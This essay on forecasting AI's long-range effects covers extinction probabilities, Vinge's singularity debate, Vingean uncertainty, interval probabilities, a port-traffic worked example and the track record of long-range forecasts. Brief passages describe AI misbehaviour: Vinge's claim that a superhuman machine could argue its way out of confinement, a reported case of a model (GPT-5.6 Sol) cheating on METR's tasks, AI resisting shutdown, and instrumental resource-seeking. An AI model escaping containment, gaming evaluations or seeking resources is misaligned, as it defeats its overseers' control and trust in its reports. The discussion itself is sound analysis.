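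It is useful to ask forecasters for probabilities about next year because we can soon hold them accountable for the results. Accountability is a weaker reason to ask for a probability of extinction, because someone who predicts benchmark results well may have no special insight into that risk. But a forecaster who expects catastrophe should usually expect some things to happen before it, such as AI systems resisting shutdown or AI research speeding up. She can give probabilities for these, and if she is repeatedly wrong about them, we have a reason to discount the rest of her argument.

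Unreliable probability estimates don't justify inaction either, because a government that ignores the risk is treating its probability as close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people. That principle is reasonable for a ban, but less convincing for measures that restrict hardly anyone, such as paying for research.

A more practical approach is to start with the decision. In a comment on Marcus's newsletter, a researcher who works on models of AI risk proposes that analysts first work out how high the probability must be to change what a government should do. Suppose a precaution would cut the risk of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. If it costs $1 billion, it is worth buying when the disaster's probability is above 0.1%. People who estimate that probability at 1% and at 18% can agree to buy it without settling their dispute.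 If it costs $100 billion, the threshold is 10%, so only those who estimate 18% would buy it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against policies of the second kind. If a government adopts an expensive policy because someone estimated the probability at 12%, but would have rejected it at 8%, it is relying on a difference that no evidence supports. The argument doesn't show that analysts should stop giving probabilities. Without a rough estimate, they couldn't say which of the two precautions was easy to justify.

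### How precise a number should be

People who object to numbers often say that a word such as "unlikely" is more honest, because a percentage suggests precision nobody has. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested whether that precision makes forecasts more accurate. They used 888,328 probability forecasts of events such as elections and military clashes, all from a tournament on world politics. They rounded each forecast as if the forecaster had been limited to a few verbal categories, then compared the accuracy of the rounded and original numbers.

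The forecasts consistently became less accurate when rounded. The loss was large with only two or three categories. With seven, the average forecaster lost little accuracy, but the best forecasters lost noticeably more. The precise figures therefore contained information, even about subjects with no accepted theory and few close precedents. This is good evidence against the general claim that numerical probabilities about politics are falsely precise.

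The tournament's results don't carry over easily to remote events. Most of its questions closed within about a year, and forecasters could update their answers as news arrived and learn from their scores. Someone forecasting the year 2100 has none of these advantages. Rounding the forecasts made them less accurate on the tournament's longer questions as well as its shorter ones, but even the longer questions were short compared with a century.

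The scoring is also a weak test of very small probabilities. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the correct probability is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, her score is worse on average by (*p* − *q*)². Rounding a correct forecast of 0.42 to 0.5 worsens her average score by 0.0064. Rounding 0.002 up to 0.02 worsens it by only about 0.0003, although the new forecast is ten times as high. A tournament can show that people distinguish 40% from 50% without showing that anyone can distinguish one in 500 from one in 50, and debates about catastrophe often depend on the second distinction.

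A forecaster should therefore give a number, but one no more precise than her evidence supports. Davidson's 8% is useful mainly together with his range of 1% to 18%. If any central figure would be arbitrary, she can give only a range of probabilities.

### When "if" becomes "when"

A carefully stated probability can get lost as other people repeat the claim. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described how this happens in *If and Then* (2007), a critique of speculation about nanotechnology. A writer begins with a possibility, such as a technology that stops ageing, and then describes a consequence that seems to need attention now. The reader ends up thinking about the consequence as if the technology were on its way. A writer can legitimately say that if we could make people immortal, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. Nordmann complains that this conditional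 statement soon becomes an accusation against anyone who doubts that the research will succeed.

In terms of Nielsen's chain, the writer has replaced P(C) with P(C|A). Suppose a forecaster gives smarter-than-human machines a 0.2 probability of arriving and, if they arrive, a 0.9 probability of transforming the world. Her probability of a transformed world by this route is 0.18. An article that begins "when machines outthink us" and describes the transformation in detail leaves its readers with a probability closer to 0.9. A summary of Chalmers's argument can omit "absent defeaters" in the same way.

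Nordmann also considers ethical attention scarce, and thinks people waste it on imagined futures while present problems go unexamined. In reply, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argues in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that avoiding speculative scenarios wouldn't ensure that people use their attention well, because they can also waste it on probable but unimportant matters. She thinks they should decide what to study by asking what they most value, and that an improbable scenario may deserve attention if enough is at stake.

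Roache is right that improbability alone is a poor reason to ignore something. People insure their houses against fire even though a fire is unlikely. But her answer doesn't remove Nordmann's worry, because a writer can make the stakes of an imagined disaster as large as she likes, while its probability has to come from evidence. If she states the condition and its probability each time she describes the consequence, readers can judge for themselves how much weight to give it.

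Chalmers puts a probability on a singularity in reply to critics who would prefer people to think about the environment or society's dependence on the internet. If there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, he writes, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which leaves thousands for the internet and millions for the environment. Even if that estimate were ten times too high and the chance were only 0.1%, the same proportion would still call for ten people.

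## Stating what can be predicted after machines surpass human intelligence

Suppose a port authority asks whether its container traffic in 2040 will exceed the capacity in its building plan. A forecaster studies past traffic and puts the chance at 0.3. She also gives a 0.4 chance that people will have built machines smarter than themselves by then. If nobody can predict anything after such machines arrive, her 0.3 applies only to futures without them. What she can tell the authority therefore depends on how much remains predictable after the machines arrive.

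### What Vinge argued in 1993

Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can simulate the consequences of an action before they take it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would create a world as different from our past as we are from the lower animals. He predicted that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within a century.

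His best-known image describes the experience of novelists. In the text printed in NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the proceedings of the symposium for which he wrote the essay, Vinge says that writers of technically careful science fiction "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, and now found that careful extrapolation soon led to something unknowable. Vinge had met the problem himself. In a passage that Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes, he recalls attempting a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. (Arbital is a reference site on AI, written largely by Yudkowsky.)

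Forecasting requires much less knowledge of a superhuman intelligence than writing fiction about one. A novelist has to supply a superhuman character's conversation and plans, and readers will notice if these are merely human. A forecaster doesn't need to know what such an intelligence would say or plan in order to predict whether a port will be full.

Vinge's 1993 essay bases its argument on a comparison with animals. It never states that predicting a greater mind requires being as intelligent as it is, though people often summarise the argument that way and Yudkowsky attributes this premise to the Event Horizon school. The essay also makes many predictions about the period after machines surpass human intelligence. Vinge expects minds to communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He expects plenty of work for machines of about human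 ability. He argues that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine, because one running a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to think of advice that would get it released. He says our best guesses about the period will come from thinking about minds that differ from ours in more than speed.

### Objections from 1998

Several writers challenged Vinge on this point in comments that Hanson collected five years later. Bostrom separated three claims that people make about the Singularity: that technological progress will become extremely fast (verticality), that people will create minds greater than their own (superintelligence), and that nobody can foresee what comes afterwards (unpredictability). He wasn't at all sure that the third would hold even if the first two did.

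Bostrom called unpredictability a very strong claim because it means that we cannot gain knowledge of the period after the Singularity, not merely that we have little now. Anyone who accepted it would have no reason to try to steer the Singularity, since they could never tell whether an action today would make the outcome better or worse. This doesn't refute the claim, but nobody can consistently believe it and also work to make advanced AI turn out well. Vinge's essay has this difficulty. He compares the Singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and says that people are free to set the initial conditions so that events do less harm. He admits that the right nudge may not be clear, but choosing any nudge requires some expectation about its effects.

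Vinge had said that superhuman minds would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson replied that this treats intelligence as a single ranking, in which each creature understands nothing of those well above it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding, whereas people have a general language and can learn about minds unlike their own if somebody develops the concepts. He pointed out that researchers had learned a lot about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work, and that groups understand things no single member does. He therefore expected our view of the future to fade gradually into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", with "no sharp horizon", though he accepted that new kinds of mind might make prediction somewhat harder.

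Hanson's argument gives more support to the claim that we could understand superhuman minds than to the claim that we could predict them. A person can understand a proof she would never have found once someone explains it, but a forecaster needs the result before anyone has explained it.

The philosopher Max More argued that even a superintelligence that appeared suddenly would have to wait for experiments, find money, and work with slower people and organisations. Businesses used computers for decades before productivity gains became apparent. If More is right, the world a year after machines surpass human intelligence will look much like the world a year before, and ships already under construction will still arrive at the port. He made an exception if advanced robotics and nanotechnology come first, because a superintelligence could then change the physical world quickly.

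Nielsen looked for limits that apply to any mind. He counts a future as predictable whenever we have reason to favour some possibilities over others, so ruling something out is a prediction. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past, and physicists have good reasons to think that neither is possible. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so a probe launched at the start of 2040 will not reach it before 2044, even if a superintelligence designs it. Computer scientists have also proved that no computer, even a quantum one, can efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, so a superintelligence could not solve even modestly sized cases in practice.

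We may also find more limits of this kind without new physics. In 1982 two groups proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, and their proofs used only facts physicists had known since the 1920s.

Nielsen conceded that such physical limits are arguably not very interesting, and he wasn't sure anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions. The limits exclude some of the wilder things people imagine a superintelligence doing, but they rarely narrow the range a planner cares about. For example, physics permits a port to have ten times today's traffic or none.

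In September 1998 the discussion continued on the Extropians mailing list, for people interested in radical technological change. In one post, the programmer Hal Finney examines the claim that posthumans will be to us as we are to insects (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Insects don't understand people, but they probably don't understand anything. They have a built-in model of the world that helps them find food and avoid danger, so Finney asks whether that model works for people in the respects it covers. It often does. Butterflies avoid large animals, which is sensible because people sometimes try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside us. In the same way, we might correctly predict some simple things about posthumans while understanding almost nothing of their thoughts.

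This is less reassuring than Finney suggests, because his examples are mostly insects that have done well. The Rocky Mountain locust swarmed across North America in enormous numbers in the 1870s but was extinct within a few decades, probably because settlers farmed the river valleys where it laid its eggs. Its instincts helped it escape birds but did not prepare it for ploughs. An insect's model can correctly predict nearly every encounter with a person and still fail to predict the one human activity that will destroy the species.

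In his replies, Vinge conceded that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, and he accepted Nielsen's examples of goals that would remain unattainable. He increasingly favoured a more level-headed picture in which the top level of a superhuman mind might be not much deeper than a person's, but would have extraordinarily good intuition because a vast internal organisation was correlating information for it. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but he was prepared to defend only the weaker claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", which he repeated to Finney and colleagues on 16 September. Hanson complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

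Three days later Vinge explained why he still preferred the word "singularity" to "horizon". People had passed technological horizons before, and their minds were flexible enough to adapt. He thought this change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. It might also change people so much that they were no longer recognisably the same, just as it would be odd to call a child an enhanced embryo. But he agreed that someone who became greater than human would see only a horizon. How much of the period can be predicted therefore depends on the forecaster, and one in 2035 with better tools may be able to predict further into it than anyone can today.

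Vinge's milder claim is much easier to defend than the original. If it is true, forecasters can still make forecasts, but they have a reason to be less sure of them.

### Expecting a win without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky later specified more exactly which predictions a smarter mind makes impossible. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that only a player as good as Deep Blue could predict its exact moves, because anyone who could predict them could play just as well by making them. This is the premise that people read into Vinge's essay, but limited to exact actions.

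The argument has two restrictions. It doesn't apply to games so simple that people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses, where a superintelligence could do no better than a careful child. It also assumes you have limited time and no computer. A reader of Arbital objects that a person could find Deep Blue's exact move by doing its calculations on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so someone who checked one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search.

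Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its exact moves, but they knew it would try to win. As a chess program improves, people become less able to guess its moves but more confident that it will win. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty and uses it to argue against the view that we can know nothing about minds smarter than ours.

Yudkowsky discusses the same puzzle in *Belief in Intelligence*, using the example of a game between the chess champion Garry Kasparov and a grandmaster who is very good but not a contender for the world title. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their levels apart by watching. To guess either player's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, so in any given position he would make the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is stronger affects only his forecast of the result, which is that Kasparov will probably win.

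Arbital uses an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue to show that you can have the same beliefs about two opponents' moves but different beliefs about who will win. On each turn, you write down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue chooses its move at random using your probabilities. Suppose there are 20 legal moves and you give each 5% because you have no idea which one Deep Blue will choose. Your probabilities are well calibrated, and they are the same for both programs' next moves. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue, while you can probably beat an opponent that moves at random.

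You also react differently to surprises when your probabilities reflect some knowledge of chess. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and you should expect to do worse than before, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

Predicting a result without predicting the steps is not unusual. A reader in *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, points out that the same is possible with coins, which aren't intelligent. Nobody can predict a single toss, but 1,000 tosses of a fair coin will give between 469 and 531 heads about 95% of the time. A comment on *Belief in Intelligence* explains the difference by comparing Kasparov with a pinball machine. If you know the probability of each bounce, you can calculate where the ball is likely to end up. But your probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves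 are not enough to predict that he will win, because you also need to know that he is trying to win.

### When the goal is unknown

Vingean reasoning depends on knowing the goal. Suppose a chess program achieves the result it aims for 99% of the time. A forecaster is 80% sure that it aims to win, and gives a 20% chance that somebody built it to lose. Her probability that it wins is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.79. However strong the program becomes, that figure can't rise above 0.8 until she learns more about its goal.

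In 1998, Bostrom suggested how a forecaster might learn the goal of a superintelligence. In what he called the track hypothesis, the people who build it decide what it values, and its technology is powerful enough to reshape the world to fit those values. To predict the outcome, we would only have to work out which few sets of values the builders are likely to have. We might still not understand the result. For example, someone could know that the universe would contain as much pleasure as possible without knowing what that pleasure would feel like.

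Bostrom noted that all this assumes the builders make no serious mistake about the machine's values, which now looks like a large assumption. Developers train today's systems by rewarding results and can't simply write in a goal. As Arbital suggests, a forecaster might try to infer a system's goal by looking for a simple description that fits the consequences of its actions so far. More than one goal can fit that record, which is the difficulty Goodman illustrated with "grue". A system that has passed every test may have learned to do the tasks or to get them marked as passed, and its record fits both until cheating becomes possible. The difference became visible when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks.

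A forecaster can still expect some things without knowing a machine's goal. In an example from Arbital, we find a giant alien machine containing superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Since energy and materials are useful for many goals, we can be more confident that a capable machine will try to obtain them than we can be about its reasons. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence. It would support another of Bostrom's predictions from 1998, that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

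Some goals require few resources. A machine built to finish one proof and then switch itself off would not need a galaxy's resources. Nielsen remarked that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for President, and that very intelligent beings may have no wish to dominate others.

The forecaster also needs to know roughly what the machine can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but does know that it won't reach out and knock over the board. No outsider could list all the options open to a machine that could write software, hire people and persuade officials.

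If two equally strong programs play each other, we can't predict the winner just from knowing their abilities and that both are trying to win. Once machines surpass human intelligence, several powerful ones with different owners might be competing. Bostrom thought economic theory could then predict some aspects of their behaviour, as it does for firms, but it would not necessarily predict which one would win.

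The port's traffic is hard to predict because nobody is likely to build a superintelligence to fill or empty one harbour, so the traffic will be a side effect of other goals. Vingean reasoning is good at predicting what a capable machine is trying to bring about, but much less useful for predicting side effects.

How much a forecaster can say past the threshold therefore varies from question to question. The ranges below are illustrative.

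| Question, if machines surpass people before 2040 | What supports an answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Will a probe launched at the start of 2040 reach another star before 2044? | The speed of light | Close to 0 |
| Will computers use more electricity in 2045 than in 2025? | Energy is useful for most goals | 0.8 to 0.97 |
| Will the port's traffic in 2040 exceed its planned capacity? | Ships and buildings change slowly, but the goals are unknown | 0.2 to 0.9 |
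| What will the machines consider worth doing in 2100? | Nothing yet | None until someone lists possible answers |

### Why use a range?

The third row gives an interval probability. The idea behind it goes back at least to *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), in which the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate or measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't reliably do either. An insurer who covers thousands of houses against fire faces risk, while someone who opens a kind of business nobody has tried before faces uncertainty.

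In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, gave an example that shows why the distinction between a single probability and a range matters. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another contains 100 balls that are red or black in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whether the prize is for drawing red or for drawing black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains both choices. The first choice implies that this probability is below 0.5, and the second implies the same for black, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. A range can explain both choices, because a cautious person who thinks the probability of red could be anything from 0 to 1 will avoid betting on either colour from the second urn.

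Ellsberg's example shows how people choose, but their choices could be mistaken. The philosopher James Joyce has argued that the evidence also requires a range of probabilities. If you know that a coin is biased, but not by how much or in which direction, you might treat every bias as equally likely, which gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss. But this also commits you to exact beliefs about longer runs. In 100 tosses, every number of heads from 0 to 100 would be equally likely, so the probability of fewer than 17 heads would be 17/101, slightly more than the chance of rolling a six with a fair die. Knowing only that the coin is biased doesn't justify such a specific belief.

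Joyce represents a person's opinion as a set of probability functions, each of which the evidence permits. The probability interval for an event runs from the lowest value that any function in the set assigns it to the highest. If every function makes one event more probable than another, the person considers it more likely. If the functions rank the two events differently, she has no settled opinion about which is more likely.

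Using 0.5 for the missing probabilities past the threshold has a further problem. As with the die, the result depends on how the forecaster lists the possibilities. Equal probabilities give 0.5 if she asks only whether the port's traffic will exceed its capacity, but 1/3 if she lists traffic collapsing, staying within capacity and exceeding capacity.

*Should you go with your best guess?* argues that a precise credence is too arbitrary when many considerations conflict and the evidence doesn't show how to weigh them. It also distinguishes a range of credences from an unstable credence. A forecaster who gives even odds on a chess match between unknown players can have a single credence, though an unstable one, whereas a forecaster who gives a range of 0.2 to 0.9 is saying that her evidence doesn't favour any particular number in between.

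### The port's forecast

The forecaster can now combine what she knows about futures without smarter-than-human machines with what she doesn't know about the others. Let *T* be the event that people have crossed the threshold by 2040, and let *E* be the event that the port's traffic exceeds its planned capacity. Then:

P(*E*) = P(*T*) × P(*E*|*T*) + P(not *T*) × P(*E*|not *T*)

With her numbers, and *x* for the unknown P(*E*|*T*), this becomes:

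P(*E*) = 0.4*x* + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 + 0.4*x*

If she knows nothing about what follows the threshold, *x* could be anything from 0 to 1, and P(*E*) lies between 0.18 and 0.58. Forecasting the port is therefore worthwhile despite the possibility of superintelligence, because she can rule out any probability below 0.18 or above 0.58.

She may be able to narrow this range. More's argument suggests that trade will not suddenly disappear, and cheaper production might increase it, so *x* is probably not close to 0. But smarter machines might make goods near the people who use them, which would reduce shipping, so *x* isn't close to 1 either. If she decides that *x* lies between 0.2 and 0.9, P(*E*) lies between 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26 and 0.18 + 0.36 = 0.54.

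The width of her final range is the chance of crossing the threshold multiplied by the width of her range for *x*. If she knows nothing about *x*, that range has a width of 1, so her final range is as wide as the chance of crossing. Someone who thinks there is only a 5% chance of smarter machines by 2040 can know nothing about their effects and still give a range only 0.05 wide.

The same calculation shows how the forecast becomes vaguer for later years. Suppose the authority's plan adds capacity over time, so that without smarter machines the chance of exceeding it is 0.3 every year. The chances of crossing are again illustrative.

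| Year | Chance of crossing by then | Range if *x* is from 0 to 1 | Range if *x* is from 0.2 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.1 | 0.27 to 0.37 | 0.29 to 0.36 |
| 2035 | 0.3 | 0.21 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.48 |
| 2040 | 0.4 | 0.18 to 0.58 | 0.26 to 0.54 |
| 2060 | 0.7 | 0.09 to 0.79 | 0.23 to 0.72 |

The third column assumes the strongest form of Vinge's wall, beyond which nothing can be predicted. The range still widens gradually because the forecaster doesn't know when the wall will come. A forecast made today that assumes a sharp wall at an unknown date therefore looks much like one that assumes Hanson's fog. Vinge and Hanson disagree far more about what people will be able to predict once they know the threshold is near than about how a forecaster should describe 2040 now.

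The table probably overstates her ignorance, because machines that cross the threshold in November 2040 will hardly affect that year's traffic. She should use the chance that they cross early enough to affect it. If More is right about slow institutions, the delay between the crossing and its effect on traffic could be several years. With a five-year delay, the relevant chance for 2040 is the 0.3 from the 2035 row, and total ignorance about what follows the crossing gives a range of 0.21 to 0.51.

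Her 0.4 is also uncertain. If the evidence supports only a range of 0.2 to 0.6 for the chance of crossing by 2040, and nothing is known about *x*, the resulting range is 0.12 to 0.72. Both ends assume a 0.6 chance of crossing, with *x* at 0 for the low end and 1 for the high end. If *x* is between 0.2 and 0.9, the range is 0.24 to 0.66.

Suppose the forecaster got her 0.3 by extending past traffic to 2040 and adding error bars, as Farmer and Lafond did for solar modules. Every year in the record comes from a world run by people, so the data contain no information about traffic under smarter machines. If she reports 0.3 as her whole forecast, she is assuming that *x* is also 0.3, which means that superintelligence would not change the odds. That could be true, but the data don't support it. The hindcasts that tested the width of the error bars could not have detected this problem, because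 none of them covered a period after machines surpassed human intelligence.

### Objections to ranges

A forecaster who can't justify 0.5 can't justify exactly 0.2 and 0.9 either, so one objection is that a range replaces one arbitrary number with two. But her answer is less sensitive to the ends of her range than this objection suggests. Lowering the 0.2 to 0.15 lowers the bottom of the port's range by only 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02.

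A second objection is that a forecaster who starts from total ignorance, with a range from 0 to 1, can gather evidence indefinitely without narrowing that range. Her set includes one probability function that treats the event as impossible and another that treats it as certain, and inconclusive evidence cannot change a probability of 0 or 1. These bounds are useful for calculating a worst case, but a forecaster who hopes to learn from evidence should start from a narrower range.

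Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) raises a third objection. Suppose a forecaster's range for some event is 0.2 to 0.9, and somebody offers her two bets, one right after the other. The first costs her $10 if the event happens and pays $15 if it doesn't. The second pays $15 if it happens and costs $10 if it doesn't. At a probability of 0.9 the first bet loses $7.50 on average, and at 0.2 the second loses $5, so she can use her range to justify refusing either. But she would gain $5 whatever happens by taking both, so a theory that allows her to refuse both allows her to turn down a certain gain.

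She could avoid the loss by considering the bets together if she knows that both are coming. Elga doubted that replies of this kind succeed, and philosophers still disagree about them. *The Learning Trap* reports two replies to the general complaint that people with precise credences make better decisions. One is that "better decisions" presupposes a standard that a person ignorant of the consequences doesn't have. This reply has some force for choices with effects over centuries, but none against Elga's argument, since $5 is better than nothing. The other is that the practical case for precision comes from settings with feedback. The forecasting tournament in which rounding made predictions less accurate was such a setting, but nobody has had any feedback on forecasts past the threshold.

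The most practical objection is that ranges give too little guidance. Suppose an extra berth would cost the port authority $100 million and save it $250 million if traffic exceeds the planned capacity. The berth is worth building if the probability of that is above 0.4. Both the wider range of 0.18 to 0.58 and the narrower one of 0.26 to 0.54 include 0.4, so neither determines whether to build. Under the maximality rule, an option is permissible unless another option is better on every probability in the range, so the authority may build or not build. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* argues that a permissive rule of this kind, combined with our ignorance of the indirect effects of our actions, is in tension with many of the priorities that effective altruists recommend.

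But the ranges do settle other decisions. If the berth cost $150 million, it would be worth building only if the probability were above 0.6, and both ranges fall below that. If it cost $50 million, the required probability would be 0.2. The narrower range lies entirely above 0.2, so the authority should build, but the wider range starts at 0.18 and leaves the question open. At that price, the decision depends on the forecaster's work on what might happen past the threshold.

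At $100 million, a single number would give a definite answer based on a guess. A forecaster who sets *x* at 0.5 gets 0.38 and advises against the berth, while one who sets it at 0.6 gets 0.42 and advises building it, and neither has any evidence for her choice. The authority still has to do something, and if it insists on a single figure for its accounts, the forecaster can supply one and explain that it is a working assumption. *Should you go with your best guess?* likewise separates how plausible a person finds an outcome from the odds she would accept on it. Given the range, the directors can see that the forecast doesn't settle whether to build. They might then pay a few million dollars to reserve the land and decide in 2033, when the forecaster should have a better idea of how close the threshold is.

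## Scoring past forecasts and revising current ones

By the time the port's directors decide on the berth in 2033, some of the forecaster's other claims will have turned out true or false. If she wrote them down with dates and probabilities, the directors can check how good her judgment has been before they rely on it again.

### The Brier score

The squared difference that measured the cost of rounding a forecast also measures how good a forecast was. Forecasters call it the Brier score:

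Brier score = (*f* − *x*)²

Here *f* is the stated probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all her forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten claims, and seven come true. Each success adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each failure adds 0.8² = 0.64, so the total is 7 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.64 = 2.2 and her average score is 0.22. That is slightly better than the 0.25 she would have scored by saying 50% each time. If she had said 70% each time, she would have scored 0.21. If she had said 100%, she would have scored 0.30, which is worse than the score for saying 50%.

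When events are rare, a score of 0.25 is too easy to beat. Suppose that ten countries out of 100 acquire nuclear weapons. Someone who says 0% for every country scores 0.10, and someone who says 10% for every country scores 0.09. The second person is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one country from another. Suppose a third person gives 45% to twenty countries, of which nine acquire the weapons, and 1.25% to the other eighty, of which one does. She is just as well calibrated, but she scores about 0.06 because she can also tell which countries are more likely to acquire the weapons. A score therefore means little until we know what a simple rule would have scored on the same questions.

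### One outcome and a series

A forecaster who gives claims an 80% chance expects one in five to fail, so a single failure is weak evidence against her. Three failures in ten are also weak evidence, because if the claims are independent and each really has an 80% chance, three or more will fail about a third of the time. But if only ten of twenty such claims come true, that is strong evidence that her 80% was too high, because a forecaster whose 80% was accurate would do that badly only about 0.3% of the time.

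A single outcome can be strong evidence against a forecast close to 0 or 1. If she gave an event a 0.1% chance and it happened, it is usually more likely that her number was wrong than that something very unusual occurred. A long series of forecasts can be weaker evidence than it looks if its failures share a cause, as the misses on energy costs may have.

Farmer and Lafond could produce thousands of hindcasts of technology costs because they could limit a formula's inputs to data from before each forecast date. An expert asked today to forecast 2020 from the evidence of 1995 can't forget what has happened since, so researchers who want to know how well people forecast over decades have to find predictions recorded at the time.

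### How often long-range forecasts have come true

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports one of the more favourable results. Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. Their five sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a military adventure novel. They extracted 81 statements, including one that a robotic ground vehicle would work as a scout. Ten senior Army scientists then graded the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average grade was 0.76.

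Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found a far lower success rate. According to Kott and Perconti, about 38% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with only 14% of longer-range forecasts.

Much of the gap between 76% and 14% may come from how the two teams defined success. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it missed the event's date by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as successful if it existed anywhere by 2020, even as a tested prototype. Suppose somebody predicted in 1990 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that as a success, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because 2005 is outside their accepted range of 2011 to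 2029.

Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, produced the most accurate forecasts, but experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true at some point. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are better for predicting when. A forecaster can combine the two by asking engineers which improvements are possible and using the cost record to estimate when they will happen.

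The studies agree more about which technologies are easier to forecast. Kott and Perconti's forecasts averaged 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues likewise found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) found the same pattern in forecasts of a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. Albright suggested that the computing forecasts did better because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. If he is right, this success is little reason to trust forecast dates for human-level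 AI, because forecasters had no such trend to extend for most of the period.

Kahn and Wiener's record also shows why a hit rate is not enough to score forecasts, since it ignores how confident the forecasters were. If "very likely" meant 90% and 45 of the hundred innovations arrived on time, their Brier score would be 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% each time. The same list would have been a respectable forecast if they had been less confident.

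### Forecasting nuclear weapons and borders 25 years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked for probabilities from the start, which makes his data easier to interpret. In 1988 and 1997 he had specialists and well-educated non-specialists estimate the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), after the last questions closed in 2022.

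| Topic | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score | Score for always giving the overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

Both groups beat the simple rule in the last column, which uses an overall frequency that no forecaster could have known in advance. Specialists did better on nuclear weapons but not on borders. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so their advantage didn't come simply from predicting proliferation more often.

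This is real but limited evidence that people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. Only 47 people took part, and they spent about a minute on each country. Just three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status in the period, so the specialists' advantage depends heavily on them. Tetlock and colleagues had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, but accuracy still fell as the dates got further away.

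Forecasters can use two of their findings before any result is in. The average of several people's forecasts was more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, and averaging helped most at 25 years. Participants also tended to raise their estimates too little for longer periods. A constant 20% chance every five years implies a 67% chance over 25 years, because the probability that the event never happens in that time is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. A forecaster who says 20% for five years and 35% for 25 must expect the risk to fall over time, and should be able to explain why.

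### Two verdicts on futurists

Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, addressed the objection that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. At the time, he helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had a stake in the answer. He commissioned the research group Arb to grade predictions that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had made outside their fiction. All three were famous for their fiction, so nobody had picked them for being right.

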